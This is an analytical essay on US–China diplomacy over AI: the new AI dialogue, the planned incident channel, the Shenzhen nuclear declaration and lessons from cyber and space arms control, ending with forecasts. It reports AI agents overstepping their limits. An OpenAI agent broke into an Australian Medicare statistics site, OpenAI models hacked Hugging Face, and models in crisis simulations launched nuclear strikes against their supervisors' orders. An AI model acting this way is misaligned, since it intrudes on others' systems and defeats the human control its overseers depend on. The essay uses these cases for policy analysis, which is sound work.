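The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American one, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry described it as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had handled the 2024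 talks in Geneva.

The change had practical reasons. Bessent and He already met regularly, and according to Fudan University's analysis, their teams had been discussing AI before the May summit. David Sacks, who had been in charge of AI policy at the White House, had moved to an advisory role in March. Bessent could speak for Trump, which matters more in a crisis than technical knowledge.

The drawback is that trade negotiators are used to exchanging one concession for another. Xi wanted Washington to loosen its controls on advanced chips, and Brookings lists the link between those controls and the AI dialogue as an issue the two sides still have to settle. China could tie progress on AI safety to looser chip controls, as it once tied a fissile material treaty to talks about space.

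So far the US and China have kept chip controls separate from AI safety. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi still met Trump three days later and called for cooperation on AI safety.

### Two texts of one agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, while Trump was sending mixed signals on AI. Earlier that week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the second morning of the visit he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out that Trump's own Treasury secretary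 had meanwhile proposed a formal system for reporting AI incidents to China.

The White House published the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
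| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The term does not appear in the Chinese text or in *Urgent* (2026), the first report of the agreement by the state news agency Xinhua. Xi may have accepted the term in conversation without changing his government's vocabulary, or the White House may have overstated his agreement.

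For now the two names probably mean the same thing, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Most specialists reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. If a later American government adopted that narrower meaning, it could decide that a faulty targeting program was not an "SI incident", while China would still expect to hear about it.

The two governments disagreed more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China had founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with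 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Washington therefore wants an arrangement limited to the two governments, while Beijing would like to extend it to others.

In a less-noticed part of the September summit, China and the United States also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an autonomous weapon caused an accident in the South China Sea, that military link might be more useful than a channel run by finance officials. The governments have not said how the two channels would work together.

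### What is known about the incident channel

The idea for the channel came at least partly from Washington. Bessent proposed it in New York, and the American version was limited to AI incidents that threatened national security. In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), he said that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Neither government has since announced that the channel is open.

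Neither Washington nor Beijing has named an office to answer alerts on the AI channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In 2013 Washington and Moscow avoided this problem by sending their cyber messages through the existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

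**What counts as an incident.** The American fact sheet does not define "incident", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators in its commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. They wanted the November session to discuss which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They also wanted it to settle which incidents governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if a government does not report.

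In the summer of 2026, Roytburg recounts, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Whether the United States would have had to report this to China depends on how a reportable incident is defined. Under the American proposal, officials would have had to decide whether the hack threatened national security, and they could reasonably have decided that it did not. If the test were whether a model had escaped its developer's control, Washington might have had to report a failure at one of its leading companies to its main rival, and the report could have shown Chinese engineers what the models were capable of.

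Companies would usually learn of such an incident before their governments did. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model that then began attacking American banks, the laboratory would have to tell Beijing before Beijing could warn Washington. Its managers might delay, hoping to fix the problem before admitting it. A duty to report incidents to another government is therefore of little use unless companies must report them to their own government.

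Even after a prompt warning, American officials would have to decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident, and Beijing might have to reveal a good deal about the model to convince them. The warning would still help, because it would include technical details that could stop the attack, and because a government planning a deliberate attack would have little reason to announce it.

### The Shenzhen declaration

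For a few days in November 2026, AI seemed likely to enter nuclear talks among the three largest nuclear powers. On 11 November the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese, Russian and American negotiators were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command, ahead of their presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) summarized the report. The war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off the agenda, and the negotiators had turned to subjects where agreement looked possible.

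The day before the summit, Isabelle Williams wrote in NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that a good result might include a commitment by all three countries to meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and agreement on a channel for senior officials to discuss the risks of AI. She also wanted each country to review its own nuclear systems for AI-related dangers, which it could do without revealing secrets to a rival.

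The presidents' declaration of 19 November, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. They also promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The text does not mention AI, space or cyber operations.

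The new dialogue could still take up AI, since software that misreads a warning is a nuclear risk. But the declaration gives no timetable, and Putin told reporters afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

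The omission is surprising because the United States and China had already accepted a sentence on human control in 2024, so only Russia would have had to make a new commitment. The three countries were much further from agreeing to limit the weapons themselves. That morning, according to the Arms Control Association, Trump said that China would stop expanding its arsenal only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons.

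Nobody has publicly explained why AI was left out. Russia may have objected, since it had joined neither the Western promise of 2022 nor the Biden–Xi statement, and it voted against the UN resolution of 2025. Trump may not have wanted anything that looked like regulation. The negotiators may also have run out of time, or the newspaper's sources may have exaggerated how far the talks had got.

### "Minimum guardrails"

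Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen, and their governments' accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. Trump told NBC that they had discussed AI and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

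The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for better communication to guard against the safety risks of AI, and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention guardrails or say that Trump agreed with Xi.

On 20 November, Bessent described a much more definite agreement. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the rule from the interview: humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

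Requiring human approval for "any" military decision is much stricter than requiring it only for "major" operations. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. Under the stricter rule, a human would have to approve each shot, which would make the guns almost useless. The narrower rule would let the guns keep firing automatically, and it would also allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the attack. Most armed forces could accept the narrower rule without changing much.

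No published agreement contains either version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the rule would work. If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But only the American side has described the new understanding, whereas both governments confirmed the 2024 statement.

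### The November session

It is unclear whether the second session of the AI dialogue took place as planned. Both governments had promised to hold it by the end of November. On 17 November Bessent still expected talks that month, and a week later a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the session as set for November. As of 5 December, neither government was known to have announced that it had taken place. The conversation between Trump and Xi on 19 November does not count as the second session, which was meant for officials to work on details the presidents had left open.

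The officials may have met without announcing it, as American and Chinese diplomats did several times in 2026 to discuss nuclear testing, or they may be late. The American–Russian cyber group of 2013 started months late, but officials still used the cyber channel in 2016. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

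## What the cyber and space record predicts for artificial intelligence

The table applies the five tests to ten earlier attempts and to the American–Chinese talks on AI. The last column shows the number of years between the first proposal and the first measure the parties agreed on.

| Attempt | Named in an agreed text | Own meetings | Agreed measure | Used when needed | Survived a break | Years |
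|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–1967 | Yes | Yes | Treaty | Unclear | Yes | 4 |
| Protection of monitoring satellites, 1969–1972 | Indirectly | No, part of missile talks | Treaty | Yes | Yes, until 2026 | 3 |
| Antisatellite talks, 1977–1979 | Yes | Yes | No | – | No | None agreed |
| Defence and space group, 1985–1991 | Yes | Yes | No | – | No | None agreed |
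| UN debate on an arms race in space, since 1981 | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Voluntary advice | Rarely | Yes | 32 |
| UN cyber talks, since 1998 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary norms | Sometimes | Yes | 17 |
| American–Russian cyber links, 2013 | Yes | Briefly | Channels | Yes, in 2016 | The NRRC line did | 4 |
| American–Chinese promise on commercial theft, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Promise | Disputed | Partly | 1 |
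| American–Russian dialogues, 2021–2022 | No | Cyber only | No | – | No | None agreed |
| Moratorium on destructive antisatellite tests, since 2022 | Yes | No | Pledges | Unclear | Too early to tell | 2 |
| American–Chinese talks on AI, since 2021 | Yes | Yes | Promise | No known case | Partly | 3 |

A dash means the parties had no measure to use. Some of the scores are judgements, and the number of years depends on where the count starts. For the cyber links, the count starts with the American–Russian talks of 2009, and for the promise on theft, it starts with the American indictments of 2014. UN members needed 17 years to agree on the eleven cyber norms, but only 12 to agree on general advice about confidence-building. The moratorium took two years if counted from the British resolution of 2020, or 43 if counted from the one-year halt to tests that the Carter administration proposed in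 1979. For AI, the count runs from the US commission's recommendation of 2021 to the Biden–Xi statement of 2024.

### What ten cases can support

States mostly reached agreement when they had to give up little. Communication channels let officials talk while their states kept their weapons, and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit covered weapons that neither superpower was keen to build. The main exception is China's promise not to conduct cyber theft for commercial gain. It restricted a practice China apparently valued, but the United States had to threaten sanctions to get it, and its effect is disputed.

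Five of the attempts concerned weapons that one of the rivals had or wanted, and none produced a limit. They were the antisatellite talks, the defence and space group, the UN debate on space, Russia's original cyber proposal and the stability dialogue of 2021.

When two governments agreed, they took one to four years, far less than the UN. Communication equipment also stayed in use after meetings stopped. The American–Russian cyber group met once before the break over Crimea, but the line between the risk reduction centres stayed open. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, note that Russia continued to share information about missile launches through those centres after it invaded Ukraine.

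This evidence is thin. Suppose each of the five attempts to limit weapons had the same chance of success, *p*, and the outcomes were independent. The probability of five failures would then be (1 − *p*)⁵, which is below 5 percent only if *p* is above 45 percent. So the failures rule out the idea that such limits usually succeed, but they are compatible with a one-in-three chance of success.

The attempts were not independent either. Washington and Moscow took part in all five, and the invasion of Ukraine ended both the stability dialogue and the cyber consultations. If the five count as only two independent attempts, the record is compatible with any chance of success up to about 78 percent. A prediction about AI therefore has to rest mainly on why the attempts failed and whether those reasons apply to AI.

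### Rival readings

The pessimistic reading is that talks on AI will stall over definition, verification and politics, as talks on cyber and space did. The best argument for it concerns verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced the INF Treaty. Moscow had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

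Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a successful inspection might soon be out of date because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a government could update its software after the inspectors left.

The politics are also discouraging. According to *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024), China suspects that American invitations to discuss strategic stability are a plot to make it more vulnerable and slow its modernization. Still, the pessimistic reading explains the failure of limits better than it explains the agreements governments have reached. Biden and Xi, for example, endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, though they did not define AI or arrange any verification.

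Péczeli, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, thinks communication channels and narrow rules are attainable for AI, but formal limits mostly are not. Treaties suit things that inspectors can count. Péczeli would use one to cap hypersonic missiles and another to require Washington and Moscow to exchange ten-year plans for missile defence interceptors. For AI and cyber operations, governments would rely on political promises, regular talks and notifications, which need no ratification and are easy to adapt when the technology changes, but are also easy to abandon.

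Péczeli also draws a lesson from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–1922, which limited the major powers' battleships. The United States, Britain and Japan were already short of money for shipbuilding, so the treaty partly formalized decisions they had made. On this view, negotiators should look first for things that governments have already decided not to do. This reasoning fits the moratorium on antisatellite tests and probably explains the Biden–Xi statement, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles. It is less useful for predicting whether a government will keep a promise once it has a reason to break it.

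Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested in a November paper that AI in nuclear systems may be more open to agreement than either AI or nuclear weapons in general. Governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of letting an algorithm decide to launch, and worry about AI has created diplomatic momentum at a time when nuclear arms control has none.

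In the same month, the three presidents left AI out of their Shenzhen declaration, a disappointing result for this reading. There is also less time than the paper's long-term research programme might suggest. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), armed forces are already bringing AI into nuclear systems, and the safeguards needed to manage the consequences do not exist.

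Lamberth and Scharre think governments could accept some limits on military AI if the rules were clear and each side could check that the other was keeping them. Their evidence goes back further than the history of cyber and space. They found that governments most often give up weapons of modest military value, that complete bans hold better in war than partial ones, and that legal form matters less than the fear of retaliation in kind. They cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

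Vague or narrow wording has undone such rules before. A ban agreed before the First World War covered only poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Accidents have also undone them. Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. An autonomous weapon that malfunctioned could likewise break a rule against its government's wishes.

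Lamberth and Scharre suggest that limits on AI apply to features outsiders can see. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they used AI. A camera can show that a drone is armed but not which algorithm steers it.

Lamberth and Scharre also observe that a rival probably could not tell whether a country was following restrictions on AI in nuclear command. By their reasoning, the area that Perry World House finds most promising is one of the hardest to verify. Both views can be right, because a country can more easily make a promise that nobody can check, though its rivals will find that promise less reassuring.

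Critics also object that the whole comparison is misleading. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the debate about nuclear analogies. Critics argue that lessons from nuclear weapons distract governments from designing rules for a technology without precedent. States guard nuclear weapons closely, and few others could build them, whereas companies develop AI, people use it throughout society, and much of it is easy to copy. Fujimoto and Benz reply that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of rivals building verifiable agreements when the stakes were very high. They also value the analogy because AI researchers already understand it, but that familiarity only makes it useful for teaching and doesn't show that it is reliable.

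The objection is weaker against the cyber record, because computer code is also digital, easy to copy and mostly in private hands. McNamara finds the analogy useful within limits, and favours a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one power makes a concession and keeps pressing others to match it. The American pledge on antisatellite tests came close to testing this idea. Thirty-seven states matched the pledge, but the three whose participation mattered most did not.

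Péczeli's reading fits the table best, partly because it is a weaker claim than the others. Lamberth and Scharre may prove right over several decades. AI diplomacy has barely started, and the leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 18 different years between 1868 and 1938, with modest results.

### Where AI differs

Shoker and colleagues point out that developers can adapt the same general-purpose model to summarize intelligence, choose targets or operate inside a nuclear command system. Owning a model therefore reveals even less about a government's plans than owning a satellite with a robotic arm does. This makes limits on models less likely, but it matters less for limits on particular uses, since earlier governments could regulate submarines without regulating engines. The models' versatility also makes an incident channel harder to run, because as AI spreads, almost any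 serious software failure might count as an AI incident.

**Private developers.** Each government owned the weapons it discussed in the nuclear talks, but American and Chinese officials discussing AI are dealing with products that companies built, and they may know less about them than the companies' engineers do. On balance this makes agreement harder, because a government cannot share information that its companies have not given it.

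Perry World House notes that the AI industry's standards and testing methods are already partly public, so diplomats can refer to them without revealing military secrets. Shoker and colleagues want governments and laboratories to exchange the results of safety tests. If a developer had already disclosed a flaw, its government could more easily convince a rival that a later incident was a malfunction. Two of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in being included in such discussions, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

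Negotiators took 17 years to agree on the cyber norms, and a rule that took as long for AI would probably describe obsolete systems, an objection Fujimoto and Benz make. Perry World House answers that a rule's relevance depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and that they are slow enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years.

That answer works for a rule about who may authorize a nuclear launch, because such a rule does not depend on the model in use, but not for a definition that lists dangerous capabilities. It also does not cover systems that cause trouble before anyone has adopted them. The speed of AI development therefore favours short promises and communication channels over detailed limits.

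The need for large computing sites is the difference that most improves the prospects for a real limit on AI. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks. Governments can trace the chips, as they trace uranium, and look for the sites that house them. Cyber diplomats had no comparable physical equipment to count. According to Lamberth and Scharre's 2023 figures, companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled 90 percent of the market for the machines that make advanced chips.

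A limit on computing power would still weaken with time. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computing power needed to reach a given score in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If all AI improved at that rate, a developer that needed 100,000 chips for a dangerous capability would need only 6,250 three years later, after four halvings, so a cap would have to keep falling. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and someone who steals a copy avoids the limit altogether.

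Visible computing sites make a limit technically possible, but it is not yet likely because politics is the bigger problem. Washington uses chip controls to hold China back, so Beijing has good reason to suspect that an American proposal to count chips is part of the same policy.

**Actions that no state intended.** AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and can choose a new target, which rockets and malware do not usually do even when they go wrong. Fujimoto and Benz describe two sets of experiments in which language models played national leaders or made decisions in simulated crises. In one, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In the other, which used twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. All these models are old by the standards of December 2026, and a simulation with no real consequences is weak evidence about a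 war. But agents outside simulations also sometimes do things their owners did not ask for.

The prospects for a communication channel are better when an AI agent acts on its own, because both governments may be innocent and both want to find out quickly what happened. The cyber links of 2013 could not stop a government that was interfering on purpose. But a government that did order an attack could blame a runaway model, and that excuse would be more plausible than claiming that ordinary malware had acted on its own.

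### The Medicare breach as a test case

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach.

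OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address the public can use to report security problems. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

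Australia and the United States are allies. Suppose instead that the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, that the timetable had been the same, and that Washington and Beijing had a channel like the one of 2013. Through it, technicians would exchange signs of attack, duty officers would pass on formal inquiries about incidents of national concern, and two senior officials could telephone each other in a crisis.

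For up to 54 days, from 19 June to 12 August, the company did not know what its agent had done. For another 29 days, the company knew but the victim did not. After the company sent its email, the news took nine more days to reach the head of government. Staffing the channel around the clock would have prevented that nine-day delay, but it could have helped with the earlier 83 days only if Chinese technicians had noticed the intrusion themselves. They could then have sent the attacking server's address to Washington and asked about it.

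A channel of the 2013 type would also leave several questions open.

- **Who has to report?** The 2013 links joined governments, but the company was the first to know. A duty on the American government to warn Beijing would not have started until OpenAI told Washington.
- **Was the incident serious enough?** The agent read program files and data on a statistics site. An American official might have called that a minor breach, while a Chinese official might have seen an American system exploring a government network.
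- **When does the clock start?** A rule requiring notice within three days could mean three days from the breach, from the company's discovery of it or from the moment the government found out. In this case those dates were at least weeks apart.
- **Whose act was it?** In 2013 the natural question was whether the other government had ordered an intrusion. Here the honest answer would be no, yet an American company had started the agent and set its task. Under the UN norms a state should not *knowingly* let others use its territory for wrongful acts, which does not help when nobody knew.
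- **What would prove that it was an accident?** The agent's records might, but they could also show a rival how the agent found its way in. An intelligence service that had been caught would offer the same explanation.
- **What has to happen next?** The 2013 terms did not require anyone to stop the system, search for other victims or say whether the same model was still running.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by EconoTimes, similarly argues that without shared criteria for giving notice through the planned American–Chinese channel and agreement on how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Medicare breach suggests that the criteria matter more than the channel itself. Governments could settle most of these questions in a few pages, and only the question of proof depends on difficult technology.

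### One agenda or several

A single agenda for AI, cyber, space and nuclear weapons would reflect how their dangers combine. An AI agent could find a flaw in the software that controls a warning satellite, and officials in three separate sets of talks might each assume that another group was handling it. In 2021 Washington and Moscow left attacks on nuclear command systems unaddressed between separate talks in this way. A wide agenda also allows trades. Péczeli observes that Russia and China can enlarge their nuclear forces quickly while the United States leads in advanced chips, so each side has something the other might make concessions for.

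But a dispute over any one subject can then delay all the others. Gorbachev's package delayed the INF Treaty, and the Geneva conference put its subjects into one programme of work and stalled for most of two decades. Péczeli doubts that any single agreement could cover technologies as different as these, and recommends choosing an instrument to suit each danger.

The American–Chinese AI talks already share an agenda with trade, rather than with nuclear weapons. Economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats in New York before the September summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News reported that Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months at the summit. If the truce fails, the officials in charge of AI safety will also be fighting over tariffs.

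Separate negotiating tracks would be safer for AI, but they should share a line for warnings. The NRRC line lasted because Washington and Moscow also needed it for their nuclear forces. Washington and Beijing could send AI warnings through the military crisis link they have agreed to set up, or through another line that neither would want to close. Different officials could then negotiate the rules for AI, cyber and space while the same duty officers handled the alerts. This would not protect the talks from a war over Taiwan, but it might keep the line open during a trade dispute.

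### Predictions

These probabilities are judgements based on the table and on how AI differs from cyber and space, because there are too few cases to calculate them.

| By | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Washington and Beijing both confirm that the second session of their AI dialogue has taken place | 60% |
| 31 December 2027 | Both announce that the AI incident channel is open | 70% |
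| 31 December 2028 | One of them postpones or cancels a session on AI because of a dispute over something else, such as chips or Taiwan | 60% |
| 31 December 2028 | Officials or reliable press reports confirm that one government used the channel in a real incident and got a reply | 30% |
| 31 December 2028 | Both publish the same definition of an incident that they must report | 15% |
| 31 December 2028 | China, Russia and the United States jointly promise human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 35% |
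| 31 December 2030 | The United States and China put into force a limit on military AI, or on computing power for training, with agreed checks | 7% |

The channel is likely to open because it takes little to set up and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has publicly backed it. He was still describing it as a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), so a start within weeks would be surprising. Confirmed use is less likely. The first message over the cyber links came after more than three years, and the public learned of it only because officials talked to reporters. AI incidents may come sooner, but both governments will have reasons to keep them quiet.

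A joint promise on nuclear weapons is the best test of Perry World House's reading. If the three powers have not made one by the end of 2028, after one failure at Shenzhen, AI in nuclear systems will look no more open to agreement than other subjects. A shared definition of an incident would count against the view of the pessimists, who expect governments to stall on defining one.

The last prediction depends most on events that can't be foreseen from the table. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and a disaster that both governments blamed on AI could make them accept inspections they would refuse today. If they accept a verified limit without such a shock, then Péczeli was too cautious about AI, and the failures in cyber and space were a poor guide.
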